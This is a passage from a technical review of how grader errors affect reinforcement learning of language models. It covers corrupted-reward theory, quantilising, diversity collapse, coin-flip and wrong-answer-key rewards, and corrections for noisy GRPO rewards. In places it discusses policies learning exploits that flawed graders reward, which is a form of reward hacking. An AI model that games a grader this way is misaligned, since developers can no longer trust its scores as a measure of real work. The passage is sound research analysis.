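One possible explanation is that a gap in one task's tests rarely rewards the same mistake on other tasks. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) isolated this effect in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny transformer that learned to multiply pairs of numbers from 2 to 9, a set of 64 problems. For each problem, the grader accepted the right product and one designated wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the initial false-positive rate.

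Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted responses. When each problem had its own designated wrong answer, training reduced that proportion to 2.5%, and the model reached 97.4% accuracy. When all the problems had the same designated wrong answer, the final proportion averaged 16% and accuracy was 84.0%. The final proportion varied from 2% to 56% between runs, but at the next higher learning rate the proportion rose in all ten runs, by 60 percentage points on average.

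This happens because the problems share the network's parameters. When the grader accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes the model more likely to give that answer on the others, and rejecting it has the opposite effect. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, it no longer mattered whether problems had the same wrong answer in common. In a simplified version of their theory, a wrong answer spreads if the share of problems on which the grader accepts it, weighted by how likely the model is to give it on each problem, exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. The pass rate rises as the policy improves, so training can amplify a mistake early and suppress it later.

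A developer with limited time to repair a grader therefore gains most by fixing the errors that reward the same mistake on many tasks. The number of errors removed is a poor guide to a repair's value, since two repairs that removed equally many errors led to accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

### Why an agent can't detect the errors from its rewards

All these studies could measure the damage because the researchers had a better grader than the policy did. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked whether a more careful agent could avoid corrupted rewards without a better grader. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* converts this into the reward the agent observes. They calculate regret using only the true reward.

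Their "no free lunch" theorem has three premises:

- Any assignment of true rewards to states is possible.
- Any corruption function is possible.
- The agent learns about a state's reward only from the reward it observes in that state.

Under these premises, no agent can guarantee a worst-case regret below half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. Suppose the agent observes a reward of 1 in state A and 0.2 in state B. In one world, these are the true rewards. In the mirror world, the true rewards are 0 and 0.8, and the corruption function turns them into 1 and 0.2. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one world is matched by an equal loss in the other. More exploration can't show the agent which world it is in, just as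 more pulls can't reveal that a bandit option is overrated.

Limiting the corruption isn't enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues also considered worlds with only a few corrupt states and many states with high true reward, where the agent can go anywhere and stay there. They gave the agent a probability distribution over possible worlds and had it maximise expected true reward, using the observed rewards only as evidence. With 100 potentially corrupt states, at most two of them actually corrupt, even this agent's long-run regret can be 0.99 per step, almost the worst possible. The agent eventually settles on the state that looks best, and if that state is corrupt, nothing it observes there will reveal the error.

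Independent feedback removes the third premise by letting the agent learn about a state while it is somewhere else. A household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful. If at most q states give corrupt feedback, the agent can learn a state's true reward from feedback in one state known to be safe, or in more than 2q different states. With q = 1, three states are enough, because at least two give the true reward and the agent can go with the majority. If the agent can get such feedback about every state, its average regret falls to zero in the long run.

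The limit on corruption is still necessary, because if all the sources could be wrong in the same way, the agent again could not tell the mirror worlds apart. Similarly, adding more judge models to a grader helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the errors of nine judges were so correlated that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

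### Choosing at random among good options

Everitt and colleagues also studied what an agent can do without independent feedback. Their method builds on *quantilising*, an idea from a 2016 paper by Jessica Taylor. The agent explores all the states and picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, instead of picking the one with the highest observed reward. It then stays in that state.

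Suppose there are 10,000 states, and at most 10 are corrupt. The theorem assumes that good states are plentiful, so that for any δ at least a share 1 − δ of the states score δ or more. With δ = 0.968, at least 316 states qualify. At most 10 of these are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt one with a probability of no more than 3.2%. Its expected true reward is at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94, and its regret per step is at most about 0.06. In general, with N states and the best choice of δ, the bound is

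regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/N))².

An agent that maximises observed reward has no such protection, because it will choose a corrupt state whenever that state scores highest.

The price is that the agent deliberately passes up the best-looking option, even when the rewards are accurate. The guarantee also weakens if good states are rare. Everitt and colleagues tested this in a grid of 25 tiles, in which one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four good tiles were worth 0.9. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action and usually takes the best one. Both showed high observed rewards, but their average true rewards were very different:

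| Good tiles | Q-learning | Quantilising agent, at three values of δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 to 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.50 to 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.77 |

With two or four good tiles, the results were close to the 0.60 and 0.72 that a random choice among the good and corrupt tiles would give. With one good tile, the agent did worse than the 0.45 that such a choice would give. The results also varied greatly from run to run, because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt tile stays on it.

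Choosing randomly among actions instead of states may not help. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 actions lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while a quantilising agent chooses between the two states with equal probability. Similarly, a language model could word one exploit in thousands of ways, so choosing at random among its highest-scoring responses might only change the exploit's wording. Everitt and colleagues give a more general algorithm that chooses among policies with different sources of reward, but they say it is impractical because it needs too much data, memory and computation.

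Taylor's original idea can also start from a distribution of actions that someone already trusts. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe. Say a model produces an exploit in 1 of 10,000 responses. If exploits score higher than everything else, the highest-scoring of 51,200 responses will be an exploit with a probability of about 99.4%. A random choice from the top 1% of the model's responses will be an exploit at most 1% of the time. This protection depends on exploits being rare. If they made up 5% of responses, they could fill the top 1%. *Embedded Agency* also leaves open where a trustworthy distribution would come from.

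*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that such limits on optimisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because they restrict everything the agent does. In the example, a correct solution that the model writes only once in 10,000 attempts would also have at most a 1% chance of being chosen, even if the grader always recognised it.

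## What random and wrong rewards do to exploration

GRPO explores only by sampling from the policy, so every update also changes what the model will try next. Accurate rewards tend to narrow the range of answers it tries. In 2025, researchers reported that coin-flip rewards had raised one model's mathematics score by 21 points, even though such rewards don't depend on whether an answer is correct, and the explanation is still disputed.

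### Entropy and pass@k

*Policy entropy* measures how widely a policy spreads its probability:

H = −Σ π(y) · ln π(y), summed over the possible responses y.

A policy that uses four approaches equally often has an entropy of 1.39. If it uses one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each, its entropy is 0.17. Entropy doesn't measure correctness, so four equally common mistakes also give 1.39.

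*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a problem that the policy solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A policy that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Researchers therefore use pass@k with a large k to estimate how many problems a policy can solve at all. Lucky guesses inflate this estimate when there are few possible answers. On AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, blind guessing would solve about 23% of problems at k = 256.

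### Why accurate rewards narrow the policy

Many problems have several correct approaches, and *Rate or Fate?* extends its two-answer model to this case. Let yᵢ be the share of the policy's correct responses that use approach i. If J is above 0, then

dyᵢ/dt = κ · yᵢ · (yᵢ − Σ yⱼ²),

where κ is a positive factor that depends on J and on how often the policy is right. An approach gains share if yᵢ is larger than the sum of the squared shares. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, that sum is 0.38, so only the first approach grows, although the grader rewards all three equally. In the long run it makes up all the correct responses.

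This happens because training reinforces the most common correct approach most often. Even a lead of 51% to 49% is enough to cause it. Among wrong approaches, training penalises the most common one most often, so the remaining wrong responses spread out evenly. The equations treat approaches as separate options, but in a real network, reinforcing one approach may also make another that shares some of its steps more likely.

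*Diversity collapse* means that pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, for 20 passes (epochs) through about 7,500 problems. The last column of the table shows their method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG).

| Benchmark | Measure | Untrained | GRPO | BBG |
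|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | pass@1 | 64.5% | 77.5% | 75.6% |
| MATH-500 | pass@256 | 96.2% | 93.0% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@1 | 7.4% | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| AIME 2025 | pass@256 | 53.3% | 46.7% | 63.3% |

The AIME result is weak evidence by itself, because the test has only 30 problems and the number solved fell from 16 to 14 under GRPO. But a standard training run produced a similar pattern on two larger benchmarks. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

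Chen, Zheng and colleagues call this *overtraining*. If the policy solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 is already almost exactly 1. More training on the problem can barely raise it, but still concentrates the policy on the solutions it already samples most often. Only problems on which all eight rollouts fail offer much room for improvement, and training on those alone raised pass@256 above the untrained model's level on the harder benchmarks. Since GRPO produces no update when all eight rollouts fail, these runs used a fixed reward of −1 for each wrong response, which makes the sampled mistakes less likely. BBG weights each problem by its estimated room for improvement and skips those with almost none.

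Some problems that the untrained model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. The model may have had a small chance of solving the newly solvable problems from the start, since a model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 60% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. The result is therefore consistent with the claim in *Rate or Fate?* that training can't create an approach that starts with zero probability.

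The remedy relies on an accurate grader. If the answer key for a problem is wrong, the problem may keep looking unsolved even when the policy answers it correctly. A method that concentrates on unsolved problems would then give that problem extra weight and train the policy away from the correct answers.

### Coin-flip rewards

Suppose the grader ignores the response and gives a reward of 1 with probability γ. Two facts show that the expected advantage is zero:

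1. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, because GRPO measures each reward from the group's mean.
2. The rewards don't depend on the responses, so every rollout in the group has the same expected advantage.

With random rewards, every rollout in a group has the same expected advantage. The advantages sum to zero, so each expected advantage is zero. Since the advantage is also independent of what the rollout contains, the expected policy-gradient update is zero. Individual updates are not zero, so the policy still drifts at random, with smaller steps in larger groups.

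In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 |
| A coin flip (γ = 0.5) | 21.4 |
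| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Setting γ to 0.7, 0.3 or even 0.001 led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. Setting it to 0 changed nothing. Models from two other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2, mostly stayed the same or got worse when the rewards had little to do with correctness.

Shao and colleagues reject the explanation that the coin-flip result arose because most of the rewarded answers were right. If a policy is right 70% of the time, right answers make up 70% of both the answers a coin flip rewards and the answers it penalises.

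### Does clipping provide a direction?

Shao and colleagues instead credit *ratio clipping*, the rule in GRPO that limits how far one batch of rollouts can move a token's probability. GRPO usually makes several updates from the same batch. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the rollout. For each token, training maximises

min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

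where "clip" replaces values outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token in a rewarded rollout gets no further push once its probability is 1.2 times what it was. A token in a penalised rollout gets none once its probability falls below 0.8 times the original.

The upper limit allows a token with a probability of 50% to reach 60%, but one at 1% can reach only 1.2%. A token above about 83% can never reach its limit, since 1.2 times its probability would exceed 100%. The DAPO paper, quoted in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, concluded that clipping limits how much the probability of unlikely "exploration" tokens can rise, and therefore raised the upper limit.

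Shao and colleagues argue that under coin-flip rewards, this asymmetry pushes the model, on average, towards whatever it already tends to do. For that push to improve scores, the model's habits must also be good ones. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model couldn't run it and had to make up the output. The responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. Coin-flip training raised the share with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that shift would have raised the overall score to about 59%, accounting for roughly half the reported gain.

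Experiments support the second premise. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. As with the triggers in the arithmetic experiments, the effect depends on whether the model's responses with code are better than its average response. But code doesn't fully explain the gains, because rewarding wrong answers raised Qwen's MATH-500 score just as much when the grader rejected all responses with code.

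To test the first premise, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. One was to update only once per batch, which keeps r at 1. None of these runs showed the same improvement over 650 steps, although performance sometimes rose or fell by chance in repeats with other random seeds.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues agree that the algorithm adds a bias but doubt that it reliably improves the model. The true policy gradient is zero under random rewards, so an algorithm that follows it should leave the average score flat. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two such algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, and its score barely moved. With GRPO and PPO, which use clipping, the score changed a lot, but GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another. They also tested GRPO on a two-armed bandit whose options were equally good, and it favoured the option it was more likely to choose at the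 start. The bandit result supports the mechanism that Shao and colleagues propose, but the difference between seeds suggests that its effect on mathematics scores may be smaller than the random variation between runs.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the coin-flip experiment with the same model and main settings as *Spurious Rewards*, but with different training software and its default prompt. They found roughly the opposite, with accuracy often rising without clipping and sometimes falling with it. Entropy, however, fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They conclude that clipping makes the policy more deterministic but provides no useful signal about what to write.

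They support this conclusion with a calculation. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and with typical settings its contribution to the training objective is on average no more than about one seventeenth the size of the unclipped part. But this comparison ignores direction. Under coin-flip rewards, the unclipped part changes sign and mostly cancels out, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If the clipped part were one seventeenth as large but always acted in the same direction, its total would match the unclipped total after about 17², or 290, updates. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out the explanation in *Spurious Rewards*, and the experiments are stronger evidence against it.

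A more deterministic policy can score higher without learning anything. If a model gives the right answer to a problem 60% of the time, always giving its most common answer raises its accuracy on that problem to 100%. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and one wrong answer has 50%, the same change lowers accuracy to 0%. Chen, Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with coin-flip rewards, which improved R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, but not the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when they replaced its training problems with harder ones. Falling entropy can't be the whole cause, though, because accuracy also rose in unclipped runs where entropy was increasing.

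Their own explanation counts how much advantage the coin flips take away from correct rollouts, compared with perfect grading. If n of G rollouts are correct, the expected loss is

n(G − n) / G.

For G = 16, this loss is 4 when eight rollouts are correct, 3 when twelve are, and 0.9 when fifteen are. The loss is therefore smaller for strong models, which may explain why their scores fluctuate less. But the loss is also 3 when only four rollouts are correct. A small loss also doesn't imply an expected gain, because the expected advantage of a correct rollout is still zero.

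### Memorised answers and low starting scores

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) suggests that these habits help for a different reason, which is that Qwen2.5 saw benchmark problems and their solutions during its original training on web data. Any update that makes the model more likely to recall those answers would raise its score. To test this, the researchers wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, which the model can't have seen. They report that on these problems, accurate rewards steadily improved the model beyond its starting abilities, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

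The test shows that the gains from coin-flip rewards don't carry over to every kind of mathematics, but it can't prove that memory caused the original gains. Long sums also require different skills from competition problems, so a useful habit such as writing code might not help with them. The AIME results are a closer comparison. In *Spurious Rewards*, coin-flip rewards raised the score on the 2024 problems by 10.2 points. On the 2025 problems, which are more recent than the model's training data, the rewards other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. We would expect this drop if the model had memorised the older problems, though with 30 problems a year the figures are imprecise.

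*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the model that appear to switch it from reasoning to recalling answers. The paper treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. This assumes that the gains come from memory, so the paper is better evidence of where the change happens than of what causes it.

Chen, Li and colleagues say that contamination can't explain their results because a Llama model gained too. But they also report that this model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so its gain doesn't rule out memorization. Their stronger argument is that contamination alone isn't enough to produce a large gain, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B may also have seen the test and didn't gain much.

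Chandak, Goel and Prabhu offer another explanation. They argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, overstated their gains by measuring the untrained models in ways that made the starting scores too low. The figures above support this. Chen, Zheng and colleagues measured 64.5% for the same untrained model on MATH-500, compared with 49.4% in *Spurious Rewards*. They used their own sampling settings and accepted an answer if any boxed expression in the response was right. From this higher starting point, GRPO with correct rewards gained 13.0 points instead of 29.1. Shao and colleagues also note that the model is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even meaningless placeholder text can raise its score.

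A better prompt or more lenient scoring could therefore have produced about 15 of the 21.4 points from coin flips without any training. The remainder is small enough to be explained by memory, greater determinism or a lucky seed, and none of these experiments separates the three. Shao and colleagues still credit clipping in the 2026 revision of their paper, but they also state that gains from random rewards can arise without "genuine capability improvements".

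### Wrong answer keys

Unlike random rewards, rewards for wrong answers depend on what the policy writes. Shao and colleagues chose the wrong answers by sampling 64 responses to each training problem from the model before training and taking the most common answer. They kept only the problems where this answer didn't match the official key. They suggested two reasons for the 24.1-point gain. Many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the rewards may still have favoured mostly sound reasoning. The checker also could only reward a response if it found an answer in it, so the rewards encouraged the model to finish its responses in the required format.

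Correct answers among the supposedly wrong labels may also have contributed. When Zhu and Kang first checked 20 of these labels by hand, 8 were right. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, and compared the labels with these lists using a symbolic checker and a judge model. They excluded 16.4%, which left 12,769 problems, and found no mistakes by the judge in a final sample of 100. The original share of correct labels may have been higher than 16.4%, since at that rate a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more only about 1% of the time.

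Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining keys caused the 8–10% loss of accuracy mentioned earlier (9.0% on MATH-500, 10.0% on AIME and 8.5% on AMC, another competition). The model did no better than one rewarded for any boxed answer, which supports the idea that models learn format from wrong keys. In *Spurious Rewards*, the gap between wrong and correct keys on MATH-500 was only 5 points. Cleaning may not explain the whole difference, because Zhu and Kang also used ten times the learning rate that Chen, Li and colleagues adopted from the original setup.

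Smaller shares of wrong keys also lowered accuracy. With 10% wrong keys, it was 1.5% lower than with clean keys. Responses became shorter as the share of wrong keys grew. On AIME, their average length fell from 1,343 tokens with clean keys to 932 with all keys wrong.

Training on wrong keys hurt pass@k as well as accuracy. The resulting model beat the untrained model only at k = 1 and was up to 6.1% worse at larger k. Training on clean keys improved pass@k. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that pass@256 fell with correct rewards, but they trained for 20 epochs, while Zhu and Kang trained for only three. The length of training probably explains most of the apparent disagreement, because Chen, Zheng and colleagues also found that stopping early preserved much of the diversity.

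The confirmation loop that Zhu and Kang describe can start with a problem whose correct answer is 12 but whose answer key lists 14. If the policy answers 14 in 30% of its rollouts and 12 in 20%, five rollouts in a typical group of 16 pass. Each gets an advantage of about +1.5, while each correct rollout gets −0.7. Because 14 was already the policy's most common answer, training reinforces it strongly from the first step, and the policy soon stops sampling alternatives. In Zhu and Kang's runs, entropy was 9% lower on average than in clean training.

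If the key were instead an arbitrary wrong number, such as 537, almost no rollout would match it, so all the rewards in most groups would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from those groups. But when Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys, accuracy still fell 6.7% to 27.8% below that of the untrained model, even though they stopped training after two epochs.

One possible reason is that random keys favour certain answers, while coin flips can reward any response. A random key can only reward a whole number in the right range, never a fraction or an algebraic expression, even when that is the correct answer. If a single rollout in a group matches the key by luck, it gets the largest possible advantage. Training could then favour guessing a number over working out the solution. Under this explanation, random keys create a systematic error, because guessing a whole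 number can be rewarded on many problems.

### Noise in the rewards or in the behaviour

Chen, Li and colleagues suggest that developers could mix random rewards with true ones to keep a policy's entropy high. In their unclipped runs, entropy and accuracy rose together. But for a choice between two options, they calculate that training on coin-flip rewards without clipping raises expected entropy only if one option already has a probability above about 82%, and lowers it if the policy is more balanced. Removing clipping is also risky. Without it, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then lost much of its accuracy around step 150 when the updates became too large.

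The equations in *Rate or Fate?* give little reason to expect random grading errors to help exploration. Noise enters the equations for the share of wrong responses and for the shares of the correct approaches through the same factor, J/σ(p), which cancels when one equation is divided by the other. With a noisy grader whose J is above 0, the policy therefore passes through the same mixtures of approaches as with a perfect grader, only more slowly. By the time both policies are right 90% of the time, they have lost the same amount of diversity. A noisy run may have higher entropy than a clean run after the same number of steps, but stopping the clean run earlier would have the same effect.

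These equations describe averages. With finite groups, random drift can make a rare correct approach more common, but it's just as likely to do the same for a rare mistake.

Unlike noise in the rewards, noise that developers add to the agent's behaviour can help it explore, because the grader can still score the results accurately. A bandit algorithm can add this noise by sometimes picking an option at random, and a language model can use a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. If a correct approach appears in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of containing it. If the added noise raises its frequency to 1 in 100, that chance rises to 15%. An accurate grader rewards the approach whenever it appears, so the agent can keep using it after the developer removes the noise. Coin-flip rewards don't make the approach appear more often, and when it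 does appear they are as likely to penalise it as to reinforce it.

Temperature adds fresh randomness at every token, which can spoil a long solution halfway through. In *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, Bai, Wang and colleagues instead add noise to the model's parameters before it generates rollouts. The same altered model writes the whole response, so its unusual choices are more likely to fit together. Training then updates the original model.

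A slightly different policy generated the rollouts, so the method corrects for the mismatch with *importance sampling*. This multiplies a rollout's influence by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If these probabilities are 2% and 4%, the rollout counts half as much. A cap on this ratio prevents a few rollouts from dominating the update. The method also adjusts the amount of noise according to how varied the responses are and how confident the model is.

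Bai and colleagues report higher pass@k at large k for Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models, and good results on science and coding problems unlike those used in training. They also describe new solutions to problems that the original model couldn't solve, but the evidence for this comes from examining individual examples. If the grader is flawed, wider exploration can also find more exploits, as larger groups can.

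## Correcting rewards for known grader errors

A developer can estimate a grader's false positive and false negative rates by checking a sample of rollouts by hand. Cai and colleagues use these rates to adjust the rewards during training, without changing the grader. The adjustment is mathematically sound if the errors are random, but GRPO's normalisation can cancel it completely.

### The backward correction

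The average score from a grader with random errors is FPR + J × true. The *backward correction* solves this for the true reward:

corrected reward = (graded reward − FPR) / J.

Its average is therefore

E[corrected | true] = (FPR + J × true − FPR) / J = true,

so the corrected reward is unbiased for right and wrong rollouts alike.

With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.3, J is 0.6. The reward for a pass becomes 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, and the reward for a fail becomes −0.1 / 0.6, or about −0.17. A correct rollout passes 70% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1. A wrong one passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0.

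The correction increases the variance of the rewards. If the policy is right half the time, a perfect grader's rewards have a variance of 0.25 and the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.67. If both error rates are 40%, J is 0.2 and the variance is 6.25, or 25 times that of a perfect grader. The correction widens the gap between the average rewards of right and wrong rollouts from J to 1, but it widens the random spread by the same factor. The corrected rewards contain the same information as the raw ones, so they can't make right and wrong rollouts easier to tell apart.

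Suppose the developer misjudges the rates and uses estimates FPR′ and FNR′, with J′ = 1 − FPR′ − FNR′. Then

E[corrected | true] = (FPR − FPR′) / J′ + (J / J′) × true.

The first term is the same for every rollout, so a baseline removes it. The second term has the wrong size but the right sign, as long as J′ is positive. If the developer in the example believes the rates are 0.2 and 0.5, right rollouts average 1.67 and wrong ones −0.33. The gap is twice what it should be, but right rollouts still rank above wrong ones. If the estimated rates add up to more than 1, J′ is negative and training favours wrong rollouts.

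Cai and colleagues tested the backward correction with wrong estimates of the error rates, whose true values were 0.1 and 0.2. It still worked well when they underestimated the rates, but performance fell as they overestimated them. They attribute the drop to the correction's small denominator, which amplifies the variance.

### The forward correction

The *forward correction* needs only the FNR. It multiplies each rollout's push on the policy by a weight, which is FNR for a pass and FNR − 1 for a fail. With an FNR of 0.3, these weights are +0.3 and −0.7. For a right rollout, the average weight is

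0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0,

and for a wrong one, with an FPR of 0.1, it is

0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, or −J.

On average, training therefore lowers the probability of wrong rollouts and does not directly change that of right ones. Right rollouts still become more likely, because the probabilities must sum to one. Cai and colleagues prove that the expected update is J times the update from a perfect grader.

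But the uncorrected reward has the same property. Both weights equal the graded reward minus the constant (1 − FNR), and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected policy-gradient update. The forward correction is thus ordinary training on the noisy reward with a fixed baseline, here 0.7. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the constant doesn't affect the expected gradient, but argue that it matters in practice because of finite batches, clipping and the KL penalty.

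The fixed baseline does change individual updates. When all rollouts in a group fail, GRPO gives them zero weight, whereas the forward correction gives each a weight of −0.7. A baseline of 0.7 suits a policy that is nearly always correct, since this grader passes 70% of correct rollouts. A policy that is correct 10% of the time has a pass rate of 16%. For that policy, the fixed baseline makes the average squared weight about three times as large as a baseline of 0.16 would.

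### How normalisation cancels a correction

The backward correction changes the rewards of the four median programs from 1, 0, 0, 0 to 1.5, −0.17, −0.17, −0.17. The corrected rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.72, so the passing program's advantage is 1.25 / 0.72 = 1.73 and each failing program's is −0.58. The advantages are the same without the correction, because subtracting the mean removes any constant that the correction added and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor. The forward weights cancel in the same way.

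A correction can therefore have an effect at only a few points in the pipeline:

- Before normalisation, it must treat rollouts in the same group differently. A second grader that overturns some of the verdicts does this. So does a separate error rate for each type of response.
- At normalisation, it must replace the group's mean or standard deviation with something else, such as a fixed baseline.
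- After normalisation, it must use different factors for different tasks, or change the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty. One factor for everything only changes the learning rate, and an optimiser such as Adam largely undoes even that.

Using separate error rates for different kinds of answer can correct a systematic error. Suppose the grader that rejects 45% of right answers written as decimals, but only 5% of other right answers, also accepts 20% of wrong answers in either format. Without a correction, right decimals receive an average reward of 0.55 and other right answers 0.95. If the developer knows the rates for each format, the corrected reward for a pass is 2.29 for decimals and 1.07 for other answers, and the reward for a fail is −0.57 for decimals and −0.27 for other answers. Right answers in both formats then average 1. Normalisation doesn't cancel this correction,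 because the two formats can occur in the same group.

In the October 2026 revision of their paper, Cai and colleagues explain the cancellation and say that their implementation avoids it. Their backward version subtracts the average corrected reward of the *other* rollouts in the group, then divides by a scale that is fixed or changes slowly. The FPR still cancels in the subtraction, which leaves the raw reward minus the others' average, multiplied by 1/J′ for every task. This is the update that uncorrected rewards would give without the division by the standard deviation, except that the reward is slightly stronger relative to the KL penalty. Any improvement over GRPO may therefore come mostly from dropping that division, as Dr. GRPO also does, rather than from knowing the error rates. The forward version also drops the division and replaces the group mean with the fixed baseline.

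El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, correct both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Like *Rate or Fate?*, they find that random errors cause a permanent loss of accuracy under a KL penalty. For Dr. GRPO, the objective under noise is, apart from a constant,

J × (true success rate) − β × KL = J × [true success rate − (β / J) × KL],

where β is the strength of the penalty. At J = 0.6, noise makes the penalty act as if it were 1.67 times as strong. Dividing the rewards by J reverses this, but so does multiplying β by 0.6.

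In GRPO, a correction that matches training on clean rewards must divide by the standard deviation that a perfect grader's rewards would have, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true success rate. Dividing by the corrected rewards' own standard deviation would cancel the correction. With error rates of 20%, using the clean value makes the advantage gap between passing and failing rollouts 1.7 times as large as it is without correction when the policy is right half the time, and 2.4 times as large when it is right 90% of the time. The correction therefore shifts weight towards tasks that the policy has nearly solved, as well as changing the effective learning rate. The estimate of p can be unreliable in small groups. If the grader passes every rollout, the estimate is (1 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.33, which makes p(1 − p) negative.

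El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models and corrected for them, which raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. In tests with artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B trained with the correction outperformed the same model trained on clean rewards. Removing noise can't explain this advantage, since a perfect correction would only match clean training. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may also act as a regulariser.

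### Rechecking rejected answers

Rule checkers for mathematics rarely accept wrong answers, so the FNR is the rate that matters most. Cai and colleagues estimate it during training with an *appeals* procedure:

1. The rule checker grades every rollout.
2. Each rejected answer has a 10% chance of going to TinyV, a small language model that judges whether the answer is correct after all.
3. The number of overturned rejections, divided by 0.1, estimates the total number of false negatives.
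4. The FNR is this total divided by itself plus the number of accepted answers, on the assumption that all accepted answers are right.
5. A running average gives 90% of the weight to the old estimate and 10% to the new one.

Suppose the checker accepts 400 of 1,024 rollouts, and TinyV rechecks about 62 of the 624 rejected ones. If TinyV overturns 10 of these rejections, the estimated number of false negatives is 100, and the estimated FNR is 100 / 500, or 20%. An estimate based on ten answers is imprecise, so the procedure needs the running average.

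The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks after training with real grading errors. In the "appeals" column, training uses TinyV's verdict wherever it overturns a rejection, with no further correction.

| Model | Untrained | Rule checker | Judge model | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
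| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The combined method beat the plain rule checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Appeals alone lowered the average for three of the four models, although they were supposed to make the rewards more accurate.

TinyV may have accepted too many wrong answers. In the appeals-only run with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 8.1% of all rollouts went to TinyV, which overturned 23% of the rejections it saw. Each rejection had a 10% chance of appeal, so the rule checker must have rejected about 81% of rollouts, and the implied false negative rate (FNR) is 49%. The same calculation gives 78% for the run with the forward correction. Both rates are well above the roughly 21% suggested by the rule checker's errors on MATH-500. Harder training problems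 could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Greatly overestimating the FNR does little harm to the forward correction, because it only changes the fixed baseline.

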